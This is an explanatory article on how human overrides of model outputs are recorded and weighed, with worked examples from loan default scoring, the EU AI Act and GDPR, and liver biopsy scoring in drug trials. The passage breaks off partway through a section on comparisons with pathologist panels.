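# Hard and soft treatment of human overrides: which prediction to report in regulated settings

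## What an override is, and the ways a system can treat it

An override occurs when a person replaces a model's output, or an input to the model, in a particular case. Lenders, courts and drug companies use statistical models to make predictions about individual people, and their staff sometimes disagree with those predictions. The organisation then has two answers but can usually record only one. The reported value is the one that enters the official record, filing or decision. Regulated fields choose it by quite different rules, and the choice affects how accurate the records are and whether an auditor can later work out what happened.

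A bank's model gives a loan applicant a 10% chance of defaulting, meaning failing to repay as agreed. The bank labels any probability of 50% or more "default" and anything lower "no default", so the model's label is "no default". (A real lender would normally set the cut-off much lower, but 50% keeps the arithmetic simple.) A loan reviewer reads the applicant's file and labels it "default".

Bank supervisors have long regarded such disagreements as ordinary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises US national banks, expected the output of virtually any model to be sometimes "ignored, altered, or reversed" based on its users' expert judgment. It told banks to track how those overrides performed, and said that a high override rate often meant the model needed revision. The OCC withdrew that guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April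 2026. Its non-binding replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions overlays and adjustments but has no passage on overrides. An overlay typically shifts many outputs at once, whereas an override concerns a single case, so American bank supervision no longer uses the older definition, though it is still useful.

### Changing the output or changing an input

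The reviewer in the loan file replaced an output, but could have changed an input instead. Suppose the application lists a salary, and the reviewer knows that the applicant left that job in March. The reviewer corrects the salary field, the model runs again, and the new probability is 35%. The model still calculated the reported value, but the reviewer's correction changed it, and a reader who sees only the 35% cannot tell that the probability was 10% before the correction.

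The European Banking Authority (EBA) lets bank staff override both the inputs and the outputs of a model in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), which cover the probability of default (PD) and the loss if default happens (LGD). The guidelines also let staff use judgement when they fill in a model's qualitative variables. The underlying EU regulation, as the EBA quotes it, requires banks to document when "human judgement may override the inputs or outputs" of the rating process and who approves the override.

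Overriding the output gives a reviewer more control over the prediction than correcting an input. When a reviewer corrects an applicant's salary, the system accepts the new figure as fact, but the prediction changes only as much as the model's weight on salary allows. A reviewer who is certain that the applicant will default cannot record that certainty by correcting the salary, but can do so directly by overriding the output.

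### Where the value goes next

A single reported value can serve four purposes, and the best value for one need not be the best for another.

The bank first uses the value to decide whether to lend. It may also put the value, or a figure built from it, into an official report, such as a return to a supervisor. Months later, analysts use the value again in performance statistics, when they compare predictions with what borrowers did. They measure the model and the reviewer together if they file each borrower under the reviewer's label, and the model alone if they use the model output. The EBA has banks take overrides into account when they calculate default rates by rating grade, and separately has them compare the model's performance before and after output overrides, so banks need to keep both values.

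The last use is later training data, the one where an override can do lasting damage without anyone noticing. If the bank declines the applicant on the reviewer's word, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, describes the usual remedy in its examination manual for credit card lending, in a chapter dated March 2007. Developers normally build a scoring model from at least 1,000 good accounts, at least 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and they infer how the rejected applicants would have behaved. At those minimum sizes, more than a quarter of the sample has an inferred outcome. If a reviewer's "default" is recorded in such a sample as an observed outcome, the next model learns to imitate the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer was right. The bank can check the reviewer's "no default" judgments only, because the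 applicants it declines never produce an outcome.

### Four treatments

Under a hard constraint, the person's label becomes the reported value whatever the model output was. The loan file reads "default".

Under a soft input, the person's label shifts the model's probability by an amount that depends on the person's reliability. The loan file shows some probability above 10%, and the cut-off determines the label.

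A tolerance band lets the model's value stand unless the person's value differs from it by more than a set amount, so the person must also give a number. If the model predicts 10% and the band is 10 percentage points, a reviewer's estimate of 19% has no effect, but an estimate of 21% replaces the model's value entirely. The outcome therefore changes abruptly at the edge of the band. The scoring of liver biopsies in drug trials is a real example. Some lenders use what the FDIC calls a cut-off band, which is a range of model scores within which a person reviews the application. Unlike a tolerance band, it determines which applications a person reviews, not what happens if that person disagrees with the model.

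Separate recording keeps the model output and the person's label in two fields, so neither overwrites the other and each later use can draw on the value that suits it. It can be combined with any of the other treatments, because the bank still needs a rule for deciding whether to lend.

Probability theory similarly distinguishes hard evidence from "virtual" evidence. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024), which presents a method for processing observations during emergencies, treats hard evidence as undoubtedly true. Virtual evidence may be false, so it comes with a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how much the report should count. A hard constraint treats the reviewer's label as hard evidence, and a soft input treats it as virtual evidence.

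### The loan file worked through

A reviewer's likelihood ratio for a label is how many times more often they give the label when it is true than when it is false. A bank can estimate it from a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the reviewer gives each label for each true class. Suppose that on past files with known outcomes, the reviewer wrote "default" for 80% of the people who defaulted and 20% of those who did not. The likelihood ratio for "default" is then 80/20, or 4.

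Bayes' rule then takes one line:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The model's 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/(4 + 9), which is about 31%. The reviewer's label has roughly tripled the probability, but it is still below the 50% cut-off, so the soft label remains "no default". A better reviewer might write "default" for 95% of true defaulters and 5% of the others. The ratio is then 19, the odds become 19 to 9, and the probability is about 68%, so the soft label changes to "default". A hard constraint sets the label to "default" for both reviewers.

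| Treatment | Reviewer with rates of 80% and 20% | Reviewer with rates of 95% and 5% | What an auditor needs to rebuild the reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | "default" | "default" | The reviewer's label |
| Soft input | 31%, "no default" | 68%, "default" | Model output, label, the reviewer's two rates, cut-off |
| Tolerance band | Depends on the reviewer's number | Depends on the reviewer's number | Both numbers and the width of the band |
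| Separate recording | 10% and "default", side by side | 10% and "default", side by side | Both fields, plus the rule that produced the decision |

Suppose 1,000 applications have a model output of 10%, and 100 of them end in default. The weaker reviewer writes "default" on 80 of those 100 and on 180 of the 900 good ones. A hard constraint therefore records 180 false defaults and misses 20 real ones, for 200 errors. Using the model's label instead would produce 100 errors. The better reviewer flags 95 of the real defaulters and 45 good applicants, for 50 errors. Compared with the model's label, the hard rule thus doubles the errors with the weaker reviewer and halves them with the better one. With either reviewer, the soft rule does no worse than the better of the two labels, the model's or the reviewer's.

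The reviewer needs a ratio above 9 to flip this file. A reviewer who errs equally often in both directions must therefore be right more than 90% of the time, a higher accuracy than the model's confidence. If the model output were 1%, even the better reviewer would raise it only to about 16%.

The result also depends on the cut-off, which should depend on costs. The count above treats a missed default and a wrongly declined applicant as equally bad. If a missed default costs the bank four times as much, the sensible cut-off is 20%, and the weaker reviewer's 31% is also enough for "default".

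*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives the formula for any number of classes, and this calculation is the two-class case. The paper sets two requirements for the inputs that matter even with two classes. One is that, among files with the same true outcome, the reviewer's label should be unrelated to the model's output. A reviewer who has seen the 10% before writing anything may lean towards it, and the formula then counts part of the model's output twice.

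The other demand is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the files it puts at 10% will default. Many models are poorly calibrated. Kerrigan and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and they correct the networks' probabilities before combining them with a human label. This correction can change the outcome. If 20% of the files marked 10% actually default, the true starting odds of default are 1 to 4, and the weaker reviewer's label raises them to even. The probability of default is then 50%, and the soft label becomes "default".

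Reviewers sometimes give a probability instead of a bare label, such as "80% sure of default". *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) calls the two ways of reading this correction and improvement. Under correction, the 80% replaces the model's 10%. If it is read as an improvement, it is evidence with a ratio of 80 to 20, and combining it with the model's 10% gives 31% again. In the paper's example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% certain that it was positive. The chance of disease is then 12% under correction and 3% under improvement.

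Jacobs leaves open which reading is right in general, but notes that improvements give the same answer in any order, while corrections may not. This should matter to any office with two reviewers, because if each reviewer's label replaces the previous one, the last label stands.

### Why the choice matters to a regulator

With the weaker reviewer, a soft rule produces the same label as if nobody had objected. Where a law gives a person the authority to overrule a model, a bank would struggle to show that its reviewer had that authority if the reviewer entered "default" and the system still reported "no default". This is more serious if the bank's official report contains only the label, which hides the override, than if it contains the probability, which rose from 10% to 31%.

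A better objection to the soft rule than its appearance is that it gives hunches and well-founded judgments the same weight. The ratio of 4 is an average over all of the reviewer's "default" labels. If the reviewer has just learned that the applicant lost a job, and the model's inputs don't include this, the label deserves far more weight than the average allows. A bank could estimate a ratio for each reason, but it would have little data on rare reasons.

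The hard rule has the opposite weakness, which has been measured. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to predicting rearrest. People saw an AI system's advice and had the final word, which amounts to a hard constraint. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person's first judgment and was right; in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. People adopted the correct advice only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Based on those averages, the disagreements would produce about 16 or 17 wrong final answers per 100 cases overall, compared with 13 if the AI's answer had always stood.

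Berger and colleagues also simulated a scheme in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. It was more accurate than letting one person make the final decision with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. A person still approves every reported value under this scheme, so humans can keep authority over the record without the first objector always prevailing.

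A much broader set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and writing or coding with a chatbot differs from reviewing a loan, so this is weak evidence about any particular bank. It does undercut the assumption that giving a person the final say over a model's output must improve results.

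### The audit trail

An audit trail records each value, when it was changed, by whom and why, and keeps earlier values readable. US food and drug rules on electronic records, in the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, require computer-generated, time-stamped trails in which changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". That clause requires the date and time of each entry but does not mention a reason. The definition in ICH's *E6(R3)* (2025), the international standard for clinical trials, covers the initial entry and every change, by whom, when and, where applicable, why. It includes both manual and automated actions, and is reprinted in the Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 glossary*.

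A log of changes preserves only the values that were saved. If the bank's software shows the 10% on a screen but stores nothing until the reviewer clicks "default", the log will contain every change but not the model output. Treating the override as a soft input requires storing more. To reconstruct the 31% two years later, an auditor needs the model output after any calibration, the reviewer's label, and the 80% and 20% rates used that day, because the bank will have re-estimated those rates since.

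## European law: a right to override and a duty to log

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers both overrides and audit trails, but in separate articles with little connection between them. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Most software that scores a private person's creditworthiness is in that category, as the model behind the loan file would be. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

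None of the high-risk rules applies yet. The first of them were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 and available on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit, hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy think tank FPF, attributes the delay to late technical standards and a shortage of official guidance.

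A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without the override that the Act requires for newer models.

### What the right to override contains

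The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets people oversee it. Under paragraph 4(d), these people must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

This duty concerns how a system is designed and what it lets a person do, so a system can meet it even if nobody ever overrides anything. The duty applies to the system's output, and Article 14 has no provision on which value a bank enters in its books or reports to its supervisor. A bank could let a reviewer overturn the decision on a loan, keep the model's 10% in its performance statistics and still comply. Article 14 thus requires that a reviewer be able to impose a hard constraint on a given file, but it does not make one automatic whenever a reviewer disagrees.

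The wording is also open to interpretation. The overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and under paragraph 3 the provider can enable them by building measures into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. An override could therefore be a button in the software or a procedure in the bank's manual.

### Would re-weighting be enough?

Suppose a bank treats every reviewer's label as a soft input and gives reviewers no other way to object. The model gives an applicant a 90% chance of default, and the reviewer writes "no default". This is the weaker reviewer from the loan file, who errs 20% of the time in each direction, so the label divides the odds of default by 4. The odds drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%, and the bank declines the applicant.

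The reviewer could not have changed that result with any label. The same is true for every applicant whose predicted probability of default is 80% or higher. For the better reviewer, whose "no default" label divides the odds of default by 19, the threshold is 95%.

That is hard to reconcile with "in any particular situation", because the reviewer can reverse the output only in some files, depending on the model's confidence. A bank might reply that Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that a blend with fewer errors does this better than a reviewer's veto. The reply has some merit, since the soft rule did at least as well as the hard one in the worked example. But "appropriate and proportionate" would have to be read very broadly to allow removing the override from exactly those files where the applicant is most likely to be refused.

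Treating the reviewer as an input to the system only moves the override one step later. The blended 69% becomes the system's output, so paragraph 4(d) applies to it and somebody must be able to override it.

Re-weighting, in which the system weighs a reviewer's "no default" as evidence, looks much safer if the reviewer can instead take the file out of the system and decide it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' obligations, leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so nothing obvious in the text forbids this arrangement. A tolerance band would need the same option, because it ignores small disagreements.

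This interpretation rests on the text alone, because the rule does not yet apply and no court has applied it. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14, but sets no deadline for them.

### Confirmation by two people

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, an exemption that covers many of the most likely users.

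The two-reviewer rule in paragraph 5 is the closest the Act comes to a hard constraint. A single refusal blocks action, however confident the system is, so a score that averaged the system's confidence with the two reviewers' opinions would not satisfy the rule. The constraint works in only one direction, because paragraph 5 does not let the reviewers declare a match that the system did not find.

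Suppose each reviewer confirms 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will confirm 64% of the true matches (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the false ones (0.2 × 0.2). Compared with a single reviewer, the rule cuts wrongly confirmed matches to a fifth but raises the share of true matches lost from 20% to 36%. That may be a sensible trade for a measure meant to protect people from wrongful identification, but the benefit depends on the reviewers working "separately". If the second simply follows the first, the rates return to 80% and 20%.

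### What the logs must contain

*Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article does not mention overrides. It prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but not what each of them concluded.

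*Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Many loans that fail do so only after six months, so a bank that deleted its logs at the minimum would lose the reviewer's label before it could compare the label with the outcome. It could also be in breach if six months is too short for the purpose of a credit model. Banks must keep these logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law, and complying with that law's governance rules also satisfies their duty to monitor the system. The rules on credit ratings may therefore matter more to a bank's override records than the AI Act does.

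Commentators read more into these articles than the wording contains. *Record keeping*, a practitioners' guide to the Act, recommends logging "user changes" along with inputs, outputs and timestamps. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, derives a list of evidence from the duty to assign competent overseers: a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route. Article 26 requires only that the overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

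*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the strongest claim, that logging only system events falls short of what the Act requires when people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures arise from confusion over who was in charge, which a list of inputs and outputs does not reveal. The paper proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each time a person exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision.

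The inference that overrides are "relevant" events is reasonable, because a deployer can hardly monitor a credit model without knowing how often its reviewers reject the model's output. But the wording alone would not entitle an auditor to insist that the log contain everything needed to rebuild the 69%.

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and is relevant to the loan file today. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or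 on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Credit agencies seemed able to avoid this easily by arguing that they only calculate a score and that the lender, which has staff, makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

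The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation it did not have, while the agency that had the explanation would have no duty to give it.

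The ruling did not concern a score that already contains a human opinion. In the file where the reviewer's objection moved the score from 90% to 69%, a bank could argue that the decision did not rest "solely" on automated processing because a person took part. This defence is weak under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. Under them, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and this reviewer could not have changed it.

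The answer might differ for the next applicant. If the model's output is 60%, the same reviewer's "no default" lowers the probability to about 27%, and the bank lends because of the reviewer's label. One blending rule could thus produce decisions that are solely automated in substance for applicants at 80% and above, and decisions with real human involvement for many of those below. A bank would struggle to explain to a regulator why an applicant's protection under Article 22 should depend on the model's predicted probability of default.

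A blend also hides the objection from whoever handles the file next. If a loan officer receives only the 69% and declines nearly everyone above 50%, then on the reasoning in SCHUFA the 69% may already be the decision, in which case the officer's sign-off comes too late to count as human judgment. The officer might have paused on seeing "90%" and "no default" side by side. Recording the two separately keeps the disagreement visible, but this helps only if the officer has the power and time to act on it.

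The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of the package that produced the AI Act's new dates, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the amendments as still under negotiation.

### The case for a person's final authority

Accuracy is only part of the reason for giving a person the final decision. An applicant who contests a refusal may have evidence that the model has no field for, such as a signed contract for a job that starts next month. A reviewer has to be able to read the contract, believe it and change the outcome. If re-weighting is the only response to an objection, the refusal may stand even when the reviewer is completely persuaded.

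Giving a reviewer final authority also makes a named person answerable for the result. The reviewer can give reasons, and a court or manager can question them. No single person can answer for a blended 69% in the same way, because it combines the model's prediction with the reviewer's judgment using error rates estimated by an analyst who never saw the file.

But holding a person responsible can also shield the system from blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. A reviewer who has full formal authority but only two minutes per file is in roughly that position.

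Ben Green made a wider criticism in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and override good advice as well as bad. He argued that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame its operators afterwards.

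Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. His argument does not in itself support soft inputs. If Green is right that people judge algorithms badly, a rule that discounts unreliable reviewers looks attractive, but a bank can apply one only if it has measured their reliability, which requires separate records of the model output and the label. His criticism weakens the claim that a human veto makes decisions more accurate. It does less to weaken the claim that an applicant is owed a person who can say yes, although a veto also helps the applicant less if the reviewer cannot use it well.

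### Authority on paper and in practice

*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, covers similar topics with examples. It disclaims any legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 14 means. Its most useful example here is from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal power to override the category, so the system might well have passed a design test like the one in Article 14(4)(d). But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

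Australia's "Robodebt" scheme matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. It failed in a different way, because staff were supposed to review the debt notices but had targets that rewarded them for issuing more. The paper also describes a more ordinary deterrent, which is that operators may be held responsible for overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Operators who expect this will override too little, and a hard constraint cannot correct that because it takes effect only after somebody objects.

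Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the European Union paper proposes a "presumption of automation", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly. This is similar to SCHUFA, although the Court was interpreting binding law and the paper gives advice. The examples are failures chosen to make a point, so they show how a right to override can be ineffective, but not how often this happens. Studies of probation and bail, in which researchers have compared overrides with later outcomes, provide better evidence on accuracy.

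### Financial regulators in 2026

Financial regulators came to have some of the same doubts for a different reason, the growth of AI agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for instructions. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important than a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the system's individual outputs. The law firm Burges Salmon quoted similar remarks from the Bank of England that having a human check every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

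The FSB explained the difficulty in a consultation report in June. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, and any of them can go wrong. As use of agents grows, people cannot watch every step in real time, and overriding or repairing an action afterwards can be difficult or impossible. The FSB holds the board and senior management responsible, and they may choose to prohibit some uses outright, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. The law firm Freshfields counted six forms of oversight in the FSB's work. In the first, a person approves every decision, while in some later ones people see only the exceptions. By October the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

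These remarks apply only partly to loan files. A reviewer can reasonably assess one application and one probability, and should not lose the decision just because no one can watch an agent's every step. The proposed triggers, like lenders' cut-off bands, do not specify whose value stands when the person disagrees.

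## Liver biopsy scores in drug trials

Drug trials for one common liver disease use a tolerance band to decide whose score stands when a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, disagrees with an AI tool. The pathologist can replace the AI's score only if the two scores differ by at least two points.

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and inflames it, which can lead to severe scarring, liver cancer and death. To test a drug, researchers compare biopsies, small samples of liver tissue, from before and after treatment. A pathologist grades steatosis (fat) from 0 to 3, lobular inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2. These grades add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. The pathologist stages fibrosis (scarring) separately from 0 to 4, where 4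 means cirrhosis. Many trials admit only patients with fibrosis of stage 2 or 3 and an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point in each of the three grades.

AIM-NASH, a tool from the Boston company PathAI, produces all four scores from scanned slides. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted it for phase 2 and phase 3 trials in February 2025, in the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. Qualification means that a regulator accepts a method for a stated use, so drug companies do not have to justify it from scratch in every trial. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the band and the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025. PathAI (2025) now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist.

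Both regulators wanted more consistent scores. In the PathAI data that EMA reviewed, pairs of pathologists reading the same slides gave the same grade 70% of the time for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation.

PathAI faced the same disagreements when it trained the tool on scores from ten pathologists. The model estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, then left those tendencies out of its final predictions. PathAI therefore treated the scores somewhat like soft inputs, with an adjustment for each person. In a trial, the pathologist's score gets no such adjustment, and it either replaces the AI's score or has no effect on it.

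### The workflow

The pathologist first checks that the sample, stain and scan are good enough and looks for signs of other disease. The pathologist can reject a bad slide at this point, whatever its score. The pathologist then reviews the AI's four scores and can view coloured overlays that mark where the tool found each feature.

In the workflow described in EMA's opinion, a pathologist whose scores are within one point of the AI's on every feature records agreement and signs off the case. If the scores differ by two points on any feature, the slide goes to a second pathologist for consensus review. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the primary pathologist's score is final.

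PathAI's *EMA Novel Methodology Qualification Briefing Document* (2023) describes the version the company tested in more detail. The second pathologist reviews the disputed AI score without knowing which score the first one proposed instead. If their scores match, that score is final. Otherwise, they discuss the case on a call and must either accept the AI's score or choose one at least two points away from it. For example, if the AI gives fibrosis stage 1 and the pathologists favour stages 2 and 3, they cannot settle on 2. EMA leaves the procedure after a rejection to each trial's protocol, so later trials may differ.

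The workflow therefore ends in a hard constraint only for large disagreements. If the primary pathologist has differed by two points and failed to reach agreement with a second pathologist, the primary pathologist's score is reported. The second pathologist cannot outvote the first, unlike the tie-breaker in the scheme that Berger and colleagues simulated.

A two-point band is also wide for such short scales. Ballooning has only three grades, so if the AI gives the middle grade, 1, no other grade is two points away. The pathologist can reject the slide as unusable but cannot change the 1 to another grade. PathAI chose a validation sample of 145 slides to cover the whole scale, and the AI gave ballooning a 1 on 58 of them (40%).

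### Three patients at the threshold

Suppose a trial admits patients with an activity score of at least 4. The scores below are for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning, in that order.

| Patient | AI | Pathologist's view | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 3, not admitted |
| B | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 4, admitted, unless the second pathologist persuades the first to accept the AI's 0 |
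| C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3, not admitted |

Patient A's recorded score is the AI's 3 because the pathologist's ballooning score differs from the AI's by only one point, which is within the band. A hard constraint would have admitted this patient, so the patient was excluded solely because of the band.

The pathologist sees the same disease in patients A and B, but only B gets into the trial, because the AI's ballooning score for B was further from the pathologist's. If the pathologist is right about both patients, the workflow corrects the AI's larger error and keeps the smaller one. Any tolerance band produces this kind of abrupt change at its edge.

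For patient C, the pathologist's total is twice the AI's, but this doesn't trigger a review because the band applies to each feature separately and no feature differs by more than a point. A trial could catch such cases by adding a limit on the difference between the totals.

The same problem returns at the end of the trial, when a one-point difference in a score can determine whether a drug has worked. One common measure of success is resolution of NASH, which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1. Another is an improvement in fibrosis of at least one stage. If the AI scores ballooning as 1 after treatment and the pathologist sees none, the patient does not count as resolved by the AI's score.

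### Why the band exists

The EMA says the aim is to reduce "individual bias and inconsistency" in scoring, while still letting the pathologist reject a poor sample or one that shows another disease.

PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a set of answers to EMA's questions, describes one such bias, in which scores for biopsies on the borderline for admission tend to drift towards inclusion. Patient A is a borderline case because the disputed point would bring the patient into the trial. The pathologist may be right about the ballooning, but a rule that allowed one-point changes would allow them in borderline cases, where the pressure to recruit is greatest.

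Inflated scores at admission would also distort the results. A patient given an inflated 4 at admission and an accurate 3 a year later would appear to have improved, even on placebo. In a trial of semaglutide in patients with cirrhosis, the central pathologist found less inflammation after treatment in 38% of the placebo group, while the AI found less in 13%. For steatosis, the figures were 33% and 4%. This fits PathAI's account but does not prove it. The AI may also have missed real improvements, since its response rates were lower than the pathologist's in the treated group too.

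The tool seemed to perform equally well with or without a pathologist, so EMA's reviewers asked PathAI to justify the supervision with data. PathAI replied that future trials could involve drugs that work in new ways, other staining methods or different patients, and that a pathologist was an important check in those conditions. It also wanted to keep the limits on changing scores, for consistency. On this account, the pathologist's main role is to catch gross failures, and a two-point band suits that role better than it suits fine judgments about patients like A.

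### How PathAI tested the tool

The main study used 1,501 cases from three completed trials, of obeticholic acid (694 cases), semaglutide (523) and pegbelfermin (284). PathAI used expert consensus as the reference standard because no later outcome shows who scored a liver biopsy correctly. Two pathologists scored each slide. If they disagreed on any feature, a third scored it without seeing their scores, and a score that matched either of theirs was accepted. If all three differed, they discussed the slide on a call, and the third decided if they still could not agree.

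PathAI tested two ways of scoring against this consensus. In the first, eight pathologists read slides unaided, at least three per case. In the second, six pathologists used the AI workflow, including the band, to produce one final score per case. Some pathologists were in both groups, but none helped set the reference standard.

The measure of agreement was weighted kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

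A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses. With the linear weights PathAI used, an error of one point gets half credit on the three-grade ballooning scale and three-quarters on the five-stage fibrosis scale.

PathAI set a non-inferiority margin of 0.1. The AI workflow passed on a feature if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from unaided pathologists was above −0.1. It counted as superior if the whole interval was above zero. EMA reports these results:

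| Feature | Pathologist with AI | Unaided pathologists | Difference (95% interval) | AI alone | Result for pathologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 | Non-inferior |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 | Superior |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 | Superior |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 | Non-inferior |

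The tool helped most with inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists disagree most. It also improved agreement on whether the activity score reaches 4, the threshold that matters for patient A. Kappa was 0.674 with the AI and 0.577 without it. On average, the AI is more likely than an unaided pathologist to put a score on the same side of the threshold as an expert panel. This is good evidence for relying on the tool but weaker evidence for the band, because a pathologist who has seen the AI's 1 and still wants to give a 2 may have noticed something specific.

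### A harder comparison

Trials often use a panel of pathologists, which a single pathologist using AIM-NASH is meant to replace. The EMA therefore asked whether individual pathologists working without AIM-NASH were the right comparison. PathAI responded by combining the unaided readings into panel scores, using the score given by at least two of the three readers, or the median if all three differed.

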